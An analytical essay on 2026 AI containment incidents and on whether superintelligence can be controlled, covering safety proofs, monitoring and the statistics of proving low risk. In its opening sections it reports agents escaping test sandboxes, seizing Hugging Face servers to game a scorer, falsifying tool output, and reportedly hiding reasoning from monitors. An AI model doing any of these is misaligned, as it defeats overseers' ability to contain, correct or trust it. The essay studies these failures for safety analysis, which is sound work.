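OpenAI missed some chances to act in the Hugging Face case. In late May, one of its internal teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The people who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or what it meant. They repaired the affected system, which happened to erase the board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had regained internet access and built a new board.

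Anthropic's earliest break-in went unnoticed for about three months, and the company looked for it only because a competitor had admitted to something similar. The two victims the company managed to contact at first had not noticed anything either. AISI was much quicker. It received an alert three days after the behaviour began and stopped every run within an hour, but the alert came from general security monitoring that was not designed to watch tests.

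The agents worked faster than people responded. According to Greenblatt, they had developed a cheat that worked across the whole test within four hours, and hundreds of them were using a new way into Hugging Face within hours of its discovery. People took more than a week to connect the activity at OpenAI with the attack. OpenAI accepts that its safeguards will have to work as fast as the agents, and says it is working towards systems that shut down severe cases without waiting for a person. The failure of the automatic stop in September suggests that such systems still need work.

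### Can developers believe what they see?

Monitoring depends on an accurate record of what a model did and an honest account of why. METR and Redwood found more than 96 records, over 7% of those they examined, in which agents had deliberately falsified the apparent output of a tool. All the falsifications they saw were trial attempts that were easy to notice, and the agents failed to alter the master records. Most of this effort was meant to fool the automatic scorer, and it only rarely seemed aimed at deceiving people. But monitors read many of the same records as scorers, so falsified records could mislead them too.

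No person can read all of these records, so investigators use AI to help. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, calling the AI tools used to review the Hugging Face records "super, super unreliable". In October, OpenAI described testing its monitors against recorded and simulated incidents, including some in which agents tried to evade or disable the monitors.

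Safety tests also have weaknesses. In a paper of 13 November, described by Business Standard, Anthropic complained that many of them ask a model one question and count how often it refuses. A model may refuse at first but comply after a few follow-up questions. Anthropic therefore simulates whole conversations and fails a model that gives an inappropriate answer at any point. It also warns about using AI models as judges. When it asked one to assess proposals for safety research, the model agreed with experienced researchers only 60% of the time.

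In the summer's incidents, Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a test and did real damage. Developers concerned about evaluation awareness usually worry about the opposite, that a model will recognise a test. AISI still cannot say whether or when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

This makes the incidents harder to interpret. If the agents thought they were playing a game, their intentions may have been better than their conduct suggests. But Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it had correctly identified as real, although in two of the four runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. A model can mistake a real situation for an exercise, or an exercise for a real situation, so a developer needs it to behave acceptably whichever it believes.

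The most alarming claims about monitoring are also the hardest to check. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources who say the gap between AI's power and human control of it is widening dangerously fast. According to NDTV Profit's *Will Be Able To Trick Us*, some of them said advanced internal models had shown signs of hiding their reasoning or writing misleading explanations that would satisfy a human monitor. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would succeed in tricking them.

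Because the sources are anonymous, outsiders can't tell what they saw or how many of their colleagues agree. Worried employees are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But the sources are among the few people who have worked with the models in question, and outsiders could not have discovered what they claim on their own. OpenAI replied that it had added safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company does not automatically make it safe, and that it might delay or withhold a release even at a commercial cost. In NDTV Profit's account, neither company addressed the claim about hidden reasoning.

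### Failed safeguards or missing ones?

A defender of the developers can make a good case from these events. The worst of them happened in security tests, where people had told the models to attack something and had removed protections to see what the models could do. Misconfiguration explains the three break-ins by Anthropic's models and a similar one by OpenAI's models at Irregular. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the companies had not fully agreed on how the Irregular test should run. The harm was limited, and the developers published their mistakes, stopped work to their own disadvantage, and repaired what they found.

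The critics can reply that a safeguard that somebody switched off or set up wrongly has still failed to protect anyone. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a test for which its operators had disabled several safety systems. Chan and his colleague Sam Manning say that AI companies often run their most powerful models internally with key safeguards off. If so, a model has the least protection before release, when its developers know the least about it. Developers have a reason to do this, since they can't measure what a model can do while filters are blocking it. But containment then has to be much better than usual, and OpenAI's was not in July.

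The builders' interpretation fits the events of July better than those of September. In September, containment was on but failed, the automatic stop also failed, and a penalty in training did not deter the model. OpenAI's response had improved, however. In the summer it took weeks to understand what its agents were doing, while in September it stopped the model within a few hours.

The safeguards also don't deserve much of the credit for the limited harm. At Hugging Face, agents that had taken control of servers used them to look for ways to pass a test. If they had tried to destroy the company's data, it is hard to see which safeguard would have stopped them. Alignment training may have helped a little, because some agents read the message board and refused to take part, and one called the others' actions "clearly unethical".

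The second premise of the argument about prudence is that nobody has shown the safeguards to be reliable enough. That premise still holds after 2026, whichever reading is right. Some safeguards failed while they were on, and the incidents did not test those that were off. But this record does not establish Yampolskiy's stronger claim that no safeguard could ever be good enough.

### From these models to far more capable ones

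Some of the weaknesses would probably get worse as models become more capable. The agents got out of OpenAI's test environment by finding flaws that its engineers had missed, and a more capable model should be better at finding such flaws. More capable models can also help engineers find flaws first, and OpenAI now uses its models this way. The incidents don't show whether greater capability will help the agents or the engineers more.

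The incidents also can't be used to estimate the probability of catastrophe, because they are few, they happened in unusual conditions, and nobody knows how many others went unnoticed. AISI is rechecking its old tests for behaviour it missed. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 come to about one in 23,500, but that rate depends on how many of the runs had an open route to the internet and on how well the company searched. If models become better at hiding what they do, the number of known incidents could fall while the danger rises.

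A loss of control would probably involve a model that was trying to evade its developers, and 2026 offers hardly any evidence about how well the safeguards would work against one. Anthropic saw no sign that its models were pursuing goals of their own, and the agents at Hugging Face were trying to pass a test. It would be wrong to infer from this either that models are trying to escape human control or that containment and monitoring would hold if one did try. Containment did poorly even against models that were only trying to get a higher score.

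Better investigations would narrow some of these gaps. After an incident, METR wants independent researchers to establish which safeguards were active, whether the model would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether the developer's fixes address the cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR estimates a full investigation could take weeks or months. METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face incident was narrower and relied on records that OpenAI gave them.

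One of the investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, in their personal view, the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one. Investigators could reconstruct the attack because the agents had written down their plans, often in plain English, on a message board and in their reasoning. If a more capable model learned not to write down its plans, investigators would have much less to read.

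## Could people keep control of a system more capable than themselves?

Nearly every dangerous machine that people now trust was once unreliable. Engineers made these machines safer by designing them carefully, studying their failures and correcting the faults. Many people in AI expect the same process to work for systems more capable than their makers. Whether it can work depends on how many failures people can tolerate and how much anyone can prove about such a system before using it.

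### The case from engineering

Yann LeCun compares AI with jet aircraft in TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*. He says it would have been stupid in 1960 to build the first transatlantic jet, skip the tests and put a thousand people on board. Making airliners safe took decades of careful engineering. Anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a jet engine to blow up, he says, but it takes expertise to design one that doesn't. In remarks quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, he accepts that mistakes along the way may hurt some people, as they did with cars and aeroplanes, but he does not think they will wipe out humanity.

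In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people develop AI step by step, like any other technology, testing it before use and continually adjusting it for safety. He dismisses the story of a machine that is told to make paperclips and turns people into paperclips. In a passage reproduced in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he writes that such a machine would be "artificially stupid" and that no technologically sophisticated society would build it and give it power.

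The events of 2026 count against Pinker's argument. OpenAI, one of the most sophisticated companies in the world, built agents that attacked another company, Hugging Face, in pursuit of a test score. The agents took control of servers, which OpenAI had not meant to let them do.

LeCun's argument does not depend on AI staying less capable than people. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says he has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain. Even if AI systems become better than people at research, he says, "we will still be their boss", much as a professor directs PhD students.

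Professors direct students who are cleverer than they are, so a gap in ability does not by itself end control. But the student needs the professor's approval to graduate, and both live under the same laws. A superintelligence might need nothing from its supervisors. LeCun answers that it would not want to take over, because the urge to dominate evolved in social species and has nothing to do with intelligence. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give the standard reply that power and resources help with almost any goal, so a system could seek them without any urge to dominate. For example, the agents at Hugging Face took control of servers only to learn how a scorer worked.

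### If the first failure is the last

In a note added to LeCun's remarks about jets, TIME said that the trial and error that made flying safe killed thousands of passengers. After each crash, investigators could study the wreckage and engineers could change the design. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence may not allow a second try. If the first system able to overpower humanity does so, nobody will be able to correct the fault.

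Developers can safely test a system only while it is too weak or too confined to take over. They then have to rely on the results once the system is strong enough and free enough to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach for repairs after launch. LeCun takes Yudkowsky to be claiming that somebody will switch on a slightly faulty superintelligence and it will immediately take over. He answers that engineers would test it beforehand, but the argument also applies to systems that have been tested.

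The number of failures matters as well as their severity. Suppose developers have to learn from ten failures before their methods become reliable, and each failure independently has a chance *q* of being irreversible. The chance that none of the ten is irreversible is about 99% if *q* is 1 in 1,000, but only about 35% if *q* is 1 in 10. Aviation needed far more than ten crashes to become reliable, but no crash could have ended aviation or humanity.

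LeCun's side can reply that most of the failures will come from weaker systems, for which *q* is close to zero. The incidents of 2026 gave people practice with such failures. OpenAI learned that its test environment had gaps and that its staff responded too slowly, through a break-in from which everyone recovered. Some writers also think that *q* would be fairly low even for a superintelligence. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) includes among its deliberately unhedged theses that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence and that detection matters more than prevention.

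The two sides disagree most about how far lessons from weak systems apply to strong ones. Some lessons surely do. Once engineers have closed a gap that a weak model found, a strong model can't use it either, and a company that has learned to stop a training run quickly will still know how. Lessons about a model's motives are less dependable. A bank can't find out whether a clerk would steal a million pounds by watching him handle small change under a camera. Similarly, a model with no chance of taking over has little reason to try, so its good behaviour is weak evidence about a model that would probably succeed.

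The speed of progress matters too. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, developers will always have recent experience of something similar. The physicist Michael Nielsen doubts that people will get so much warning. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he recalls that Admiral William Leahy told President Truman, "as an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy's mistake shows that a jump can surprise people who know the older technology well, though it does not show that AI will advance in jumps.

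Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AI companies have the habits Pinker relies on. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on their *If Anyone Builds It* website, cites Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing, whose managers played down known flaws in the 737 MAX. Two crashes of that aircraft killed 346 people. Both companies cut corners and are still among the largest in their industries. They also knew how to build a clean car and a safe aeroplane, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody using today's methods could build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe.

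But the 737 MAX also supports LeCun, because regulators grounded the aircraft and Boeing corrected the fault. His comparison of AI to aircraft fails only if the first catastrophic AI failure leaves nobody able to take the systems out of use.

### A proof about harmful programs

If people might get only one try, they would want proof in advance that the system is safe. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021) that no general method could provide such proof.

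They start from the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can answer this correctly for every program and every input. If somebody had written a perfect halting checker, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, stopping if the prediction is that it will run forever and vice versa. The checker would be wrong about this program either way, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

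Alfonseca and colleagues then show that a perfect checker for harm would also be a perfect checker for halting:

1. Assume that there is a procedure called Harm. For any program *R* and any input *D*, it always finishes, and it correctly reports whether running *R* on *D* will harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then does something that harms people.
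3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful step only if *T* stops. So it harms people if *T* stops, and harms nobody if *T* runs forever.
4. Run Harm on HaltHarm. The answer reveals whether *T* stops.
5. This works for every *T* and *I*, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that no procedure can do that, so Harm cannot exist.

To apply this to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. They call it containable if a control strategy can block it whenever there is reason to predict it will harm people and let it act otherwise. A strategy that always did this correctly would need the Harm procedure, so they conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligence.

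### What the proof leaves open

The proof that Harm cannot exist is sound, but it rules out much less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that no single procedure gives the right answer about every program. It may still be possible to prove that one particular program is safe, or that every program of some restricted kind is. Yampolskiy, whose own case depends on impossibility results, notes this limit in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), writing that the proof succeeds "only for arbitrary programs".

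The same kind of result applies to ordinary software. As Alfonseca and colleagues explain, no general procedure can decide whether a program accepts exactly one password. Programmers still write reliable password checkers, because they choose designs they can understand.

The paper's busy beaver example now illustrates the point even better. A busy beaver is a tiny program that writes more symbols before stopping than any other program of its size that stops. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, the best known program with five internal states stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and mathematicians could not tell whether about 40 others would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the remaining cases and proved that no five-state program that stops runs for longer, although no general method for finding busy beavers can exist. But the proof came more than 60 years after the mathematician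 Tibor Radó posed the problem, and the programs were far simpler than any AI system.

The definition of containment is also stricter than people need, because a gatekeeper could be useful even if it blocked many harmless actions. The theorem does not rule out a gatekeeper that spends, say, an hour searching for a proof that a proposed action is safe, and blocks the action if it finds none. Such a gatekeeper would never approve a harmful action, provided that its definition of harm was right.

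Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They acknowledge that engineers already verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but answer that people want a superintelligence for open-ended problems such as epidemics and poverty, and that a system restricted enough to verify would be no help with those. That may be true, but the theorem does not prove this claim about usefulness.

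### Proving safety within a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Bengio co-authored, sets out a way to prove safety claims about AI systems that do act in the world. The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system will meet the specification if the world model is right. The proof may set an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

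An AI-controlled insulin pump shows how this could work. The world model would be a set of equations for how insulin, food and exercise change a patient's blood sugar. The specification might require a 99.9999% chance that blood sugar stays within a safe range all day. The verifier would have to prove that the pump's program meets this requirement in every situation the equations allow.

Proofs are attractive mainly because checking one is much easier than finding one. A short, simple program could check a proof written by a superintelligence, and the check would work even if the superintelligence was dishonest. This helps with Good's suggestion that the machine could tell people how to control it, because they would no longer have to trust its answer. It also weakens Hunt and Yampolskiy's claim that people would need to predict a superintelligence's choices, since they would only need to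 know that the choices stay within certain bounds.

But the proof is only as good as the world model. If the equations leave out a medicine that changes how the patient responds to insulin, the proof remains valid and the patient may still die. Let *e* be the proven limit on the chance of harm when the model is right, and *d* the chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. The total risk can then be as high as

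*d* + (1 − *d*) × *e*.

If *e* is one in a billion and *d* is 1 in 100, the guarantee only limits the risk of failure to about 1 in 100. A better proof would hardly lower that limit, though a better model would. Nobody can prove that a model's equations match reality, so people have to check them by observation.

Doctors have decades of observations about insulin, but nobody has comparable evidence about a system that writes software, negotiates contracts and talks to millions of people, where much of the possible harm depends on how those people react. Safety rules for such a system are also hard to specify. A rule against manipulating voters, for example, would need a mathematical definition that separates manipulation from honest persuasion. A capable system might then find actions that satisfy the rule's wording but not its purpose. Bengio himself has this worry about approximate safety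 rules.

LeCun's preferred design faces the same problem. In a talk quoted in *AMI not AGI?*, he said he wants systems that are safe by design and "not by fine-tuning". He would hard-wire objectives into the system so that it could not produce an output that broke its guardrails. He told TIME that writing the guardrails is easier than people think because it resembles writing laws. But legislators usually find and fix a law's loopholes after somebody has used them, and developers might not get that chance if a superintelligence found a loophole in its guardrails.

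In 2026 guaranteed safety was still a research programme. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency backed the idea with £59 million in 2024. But the safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic described in 2026 relied on training, containment, monitoring and tests, and neither company had published a proof of this kind for a frontier model. The approach looks most promising for narrow jobs such as running a pump or balancing a power grid, where engineers already have good equations. An AI restricted to such jobs could be very useful, but it would be much narrower than the general system the companies are trying to build.

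### Limits that apply to any intelligence

Computation, information theory and physics would limit even a superintelligence, and people may be able to build safeguards that rely on those limits. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater summarise a 2025 report they wrote on this idea for RAND, an American research institute. They present the idea as a hypothesis for engineers to test. They think such safeguards might block or delay a hostile AI and make it easier to detect, but they do not promise perfect containment.

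In one thought experiment, Alice sends Bob a secret message and an AI called AIvan tries to read it. The defenders add a layer of protection against each more powerful version of AIvan. They move their keys offline, shield their equipment to stop stray signals from leaking, and switch to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad.

For a one-time pad, Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a secret, random key as long as the message, and use it only once. Alice combines each letter of the message with one letter of the key. If AIvan intercepts a six-letter result, one possible key turns it into ATTACK and another turns it into RETIRE, and both keys were equally likely. In symbols,

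P(message | intercepted text) = P(message).

Seeing only the text does not make any message of that length more or less likely, so greater intelligence doesn't help AIvan tell the messages apart.

A one-time pad protects a message without any superintelligent help. This matters because many people assume that such defences are hopeless. *Option control* discusses the hypothesis that only another superintelligent agent could stop a superintelligent agent from gaining a decisive advantage. If that were true, people would have to trust one system they could not check to protect them from another.

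AIvan could still try to get the key from Alice. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion doesn't always work, that an attempt may expose the AI, and that defenders can require several people to approve anything important. But one convincing forged order might fool all of them, a common-cause failure.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the RAND report, objects that humans have already beaten several of the safeguards the report recommends. For example, Stuxnet, a malicious program written to sabotage Iran's nuclear centrifuges, reached computers with no internet connection. The commentary also expresses doubt that anyone could protect everything an AI might turn into a weapon, from water supplies to self-driving cars. But it argues that hardening has a major advantage, because a defence at the point of attack works no matter who built the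 AI, while alignment and containment protect people only from systems whose developers use them.

Limits of this kind provide usable safeguards for some narrow purposes, such as keeping a secret or preventing a machine from starting until two people in different buildings turn a key, but they do not provide a general method of control. A chess program follows the same rules as its human opponent and still wins, because the rules leave plenty of room for better play. Nielsen likewise accepts that physics and computational complexity would constrain a superintelligence, but expects it to do things that would seem almost magical today.

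The limits are also most helpful before an AI escapes. In another RAND paper, Vermeer looked at how people might fight a rogue AI that had already spread around the world. Some of the measures he considered would badly disrupt essential services and would probably still not fully work, because the internet has many alternative routes. Specialised AI used to hunt the rogue system might itself get out of control. He concluded that existing technical tools were unlikely to offer a reliable solution.

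### Oversight that has to last

Even a method of control that worked at first would have to keep working. Cappelen and colleagues describe four main ways humanity might survive AI for thousands of years, which they call survival stories. Scientific barriers might prevent extremely powerful AI. People might ban it. Such AI might exist but have goals that give it no reason to destroy humanity. Or people might reliably detect and disable any system that did have such a reason, which they call oversight.

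They treat the four stories as layers of protection and estimate the chance that each would succeed if the ones before it had failed. If each has a 50% chance, the probability of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. At 90% each it is 1 in 10,000, and at 10% each it is about 66%. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, and their range is too wide to guide a decision. But they do show that an optimist who thinks the probability of destruction is very low has to be confident about several stories, or almost certain about one.

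Cappelen and colleagues are doubtful about oversight because every method depends on something fallible, such as a person who reviews alarms, a shutdown switch or a piece of monitoring code. Small risks add up over centuries, as in Yampolskiy's argument. As AI systems become more powerful, old methods of control also may not work on them.

If people use AI to improve safeguards, safety might advance faster than danger. Cappelen and colleagues accept that this could be true most of the time. But a new capability will sometimes arrive before anyone has a safeguard for it. Enough of these gaps would eventually make a catastrophe likely, even if there were no risk between them.

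They also think that safe systems would not stay safe for long, because developers would cite their safety to justify building more powerful ones. In one of their scenarios, a safeguard in 2030 stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the city is unharmed, nobody restricts further development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same safeguard and destroys humanity. Developers could agree to stop before that point, and OpenAI has proposed some limits on superintelligence. But if a slightly less controllable system is much more powerful, somebody will always be tempted to build it.

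This is a good argument that oversight would be hard to maintain, but it does not show that oversight must fail. Like Yampolskiy's argument, it does not hold if the risk from each new gap shrinks quickly enough. AI may stop gaining dangerous new capabilities if the physical limits that Vermeer and Heitzenrater describe also cap how capable it can become. Cappelen and colleagues also assume, when they assess oversight, that powerful AI systems already have dangerous goals. If alignment worked for most systems, the overseers would have to catch only the exceptions.

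### What remains dangerous under control

The surest way to control a superintelligence is to isolate it completely. Alfonseca and colleagues imagine one inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and point out that people would then lose its enormous potential benefits. To get any benefit, people have to let out some of its output, and as they let it do more, it becomes more useful and harder to control. If the system may only send out mathematical proofs, people can check each one before they use it. If it designs medicines, they have to test the medicines on patients, and some effects may take years to appear. If it runs a company, it makes thousands of decisions that nobody has time to check.

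Even a system that stayed under control could be dangerous, because the people controlling it could use it to cause harm. Nielsen thinks the debate has focused too much on whether AI will escape and too little on the power it will give its users. He describes the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s. According to a historian he quotes, police found that the cult had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill more than four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens. Nielsen fears that a superintelligence would give such groups the competence they have mostly lacked.

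Developers can train a model to refuse such people. Nielsen replies that armies, open-source groups and others will want models that refuse less, and will build them with the same techniques. Safeguards are also cheap to remove from a model that anyone can download. He cites an experiment in which researchers retrained an open model for a few hundred dollars and made it far more helpful with dangerous biology. Refusals therefore protect people best while only a few careful developers have the most capable systems.

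Nielsen goes further and argues that work on alignment can make matters worse. Training on human ratings made ChatGPT polite enough to become a popular product, and its success drew money and talent into the race for superintelligence. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra gives his argument some support, since a better-behaved model would presumably have reached the market sooner. But it is hard to know how much slower the race would have been with worse alignment, or how many more accidents there would have been. Nielsen says that keeping control of AI may well be helpful and desirable, but he objects to treating it as the whole problem.

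Nielsen thinks the best reply is that society will deal with dangers as they appear, as it usually has. With help from AI, governments can control laboratory equipment, companies can screen orders for genetic material, and the police can watch for people planning mass murder. He expects this to work well in the short term. But he worries that AI will later discover a "recipe for ruin", his term for a cheap and easy way to kill most of humanity, before institutions have any defence against it. Nobody knows whether such a recipe exists. If one does, then even if a developer proved that its own model would never escape or disobey, people would still need protection from what users could make with other developers' models.

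## How could anyone show that a catastrophic failure is unlikely enough?

Nobody can prove that an airliner or a nuclear power station will never fail, so regulators ask the makers to show that a disaster is very unlikely. Regulators have decades of practice in judging whether a maker has shown this, and AI companies now want to borrow these methods. But much of the evidence these methods rely on comes from long experience with similar machines, and nobody has any experience with a superintelligence.

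### What aircraft makers and reactor operators have to show

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a failure catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. That is a far smaller disaster than the one AI's critics fear, but under the FAA's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the maker of an airliner still has to show that each such failure has an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, or less.

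The figure comes from a goal for all of an aircraft's systems together, which the International Federation of Airworthiness gives as less than one accident per 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could cause a fatal accident, each can have only a hundredth of that risk, or less than one occurrence per billion flight hours. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they will fly 90 million hours in total, and a failure that just meets the target will have about a 9% chance of ever happening to any of them.

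Nuclear regulators express accident risk as a chance per year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmarks, per reactor per year, are below 1 in 10,000 for severe core damage and below 1 in 100,000 for a large early release of radioactivity. For new designs, its benchmark for a large release is below 1 in a million.

Engineers can't watch a reactor for 10,000 years to check its safety, so they break a disaster down into smaller failures that they have seen often enough to count. They then draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of these failures that would lead to disaster. Suppose a reactor loses its outside power supply once in 20 years, and each of its two emergency generators fails to start 1 time in 100. If the generators fail independently, the reactor will lose all power about once in 200,000 years (1/20 × 1/100 × 1/100 per year). Operators regularly test their generators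 by starting them, so the 1 in 100 can be estimated from thousands of real attempts. The engineers calculate the rate of the disaster from failure rates they have measured.

Multiplying the two generators' failure probabilities gives too low a figure if one cause can stop both. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami knocked out the emergency generators of three running reactors, and all three cores melted. With Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, at least five power reactors have suffered severe core damage in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or about 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year. This is two and a half times the American benchmark, though the comparison is rough because Chernobyl was a Soviet design that no American regulator had approved. But a record this long at least lets regulators discover that a calculation was too optimistic.

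The FAA says that numbers alone are generally not enough to show that a catastrophic aircraft failure is unlikely enough. It also requires the maker to assume that any single part will fail during a flight, however reliable the part is, and to show that the failure would not be catastrophic.

A backup that has failed unnoticed is useless when the main system breaks, so the maker must eliminate hidden failures where it can. Where it can't, one accepted method is to check often enough that the chance of a hidden fault being present stays below 1 in 1,000. The main system must then fail no more than about once in a million hours for the combination to meet the target.

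These rules would be hard to meet with today's AI. Under the rule on single failures, a developer would have to show that the remaining safeguards would prevent a catastrophe even if alignment training had failed completely. The rule on hidden failures would require regular checks for hidden flaws in a model's aims, and nobody has a reliable way to do this.

The FAA says nobody can yet usefully quantify the chance that a pilot or mechanic will make a mistake, and it accepts that a complex system may have too many possible states to test them all. For such systems, which include most of an airliner's software, makers can use "development assurance" instead. They write down every requirement, check that the requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them, with more rigour where failure would do more harm.

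### How much can testing show?

AI developers rely much more on testing, but even a clean set of tests can only put an upper limit on the failure rate. A system that fails with probability *p* in each trial has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of passing all *n* independent trials, which is less than 5% when *p* is greater than about 3/*n*. Statisticians therefore use 3/*n* as the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* clean trials, at 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean trials, a developer can conclude at that confidence level only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If the model then handles a billion requests, a rate just under the limit would mean about a million failures. Even if none of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched in July had gone wrong, they would have supported a limit of only about 1 in 47,000.

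Confirming aviation's target this way would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. That is roughly 342,000 years for a single machine, or 34 years for 10,000 machines running at the same time.

AI developers have an advantage over aircraft makers here, because they can copy a model. A million copies running at once would accumulate 3 billion hours in about four months. That would be very expensive, but a rich company might manage it if the number of hours were the only difficulty.

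Copies of one model all share any hidden flaw, so running a million of them doesn't provide a million independent trials. Suppose a developer claims that its next frontier model has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe while it is in use. One trial of this claim is the whole working life of one model, so the developer would need a clean record from about 3,000 comparable models to support it with 95% confidence. If companies had released 50 frontier models without a catastrophe, that record would only rule out a risk above about 6%, and only if the next model is like those 50. The actual risk could be much lower.

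### What software engineers found in 1993

Engineers faced the same problem when aircraft began to depend on computers. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA studied it in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered plain testing and two ways to avoid needing so many hours of it, but neither alternative worked.

One approach is to find faults, repair them, and project the improving trend into the future. However, projecting down to the failure rates that aviation needs would still take far too much testing.

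The other was to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the other versions could outvote a mistake in one. If each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But engineers have to know that the failures are independent, and they can confirm this by testing only if they watch for joint failures, which takes as many hours as testing the whole system directly. Experiments had already shown that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs, and researchers later found the same for programs written by AI coding agents.

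The same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini published *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They worked out what a person should expect of a program if the only thing known about it is that it has run for *t* hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another *s* hours is then roughly

*t* / (*t* + *s*).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has only about an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. To be 99.9% sure that it will run through the coming year without a failure, someone would need a record of 999 years without one.

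People usually know more than this about a program, such as who wrote it and how carefully. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that such evidence helps but found it insufficient, because a short test can justify an extreme claim only for someone who already had very strong reasons to believe it. They concluded that nobody had a method for validating such extreme reliability in complex software.

Yet airliners have depended on software since the late 1980s and very rarely crash. Perhaps the software was as reliable as its makers hoped, although nobody could have shown this in advance. People already trust their lives to programs without statistical proof, as a defender of the AI companies can fairly point out. But flight software carries out a written specification, and engineers can trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. It does not search for ways round its restrictions. If it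 fails, one aircraft crashes, and regulators can ground the others. Engineers cannot trace a frontier model's behaviour to a specification in this way, and the model can search for ways round its restrictions. If a superintelligence failed, the harm might not be limited to one accident that regulators could respond to.

### Why AI tests are weaker still

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are representative, meaning that the system meets the same conditions in the tests as in use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways this assumption can fail for AI.

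The first problem is a rare input that makes a system misbehave disastrously, called a black swan. Suppose one request in 10 million triggers such a failure. A test of 100,000 requests has about a 1% chance of including one, while a model that handles a billion requests will receive about 100. A larger test would help with this problem.

It would help less with the second, "distribution shift", in which the conditions of use differ from those of the test. For example, evaluators might spend a few weeks looking for ways to make a model ignore its safety rules, while millions of users look for them every day.

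If a model recognises tests, the trials are unrepresentative, and the effect is hard to measure. Suppose it recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those whatever its real tendencies are. Then, of 3,000 trials without a failure, only 300 count as evidence, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The developer can't make this correction without knowing how often the model recognised a test.

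Developers also retrain models, give them new tools and connect them to new data, so a test result may describe a version that no one uses any more. GPT-6.1 Astra turned out less honest than its predecessor, and OpenAI's model for long tasks failed in ways that existing tests had not covered. New abilities can bring new kinds of failure, which nobody can count until they think to look for them.

Even a successful repair temporarily leaves developers with less statistical evidence that their model is safe. If a model fails on trial 2,000 and they retrain it, the retrained model has not yet completed any trials without a failure. If they keep adjusting a model until it passes a particular test, the final pass is weak evidence, because they would have kept adjusting it until it passed.

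### The chance that the argument is wrong

A careful calculation can produce a very small number, but the calculation itself may contain a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), using as one of their examples the fear that a particle accelerator could destroy the Earth. When scientists report that the chance of a disaster is one in a billion, they really mean that it is one in a billion if their argument is sound. The full probability is

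P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

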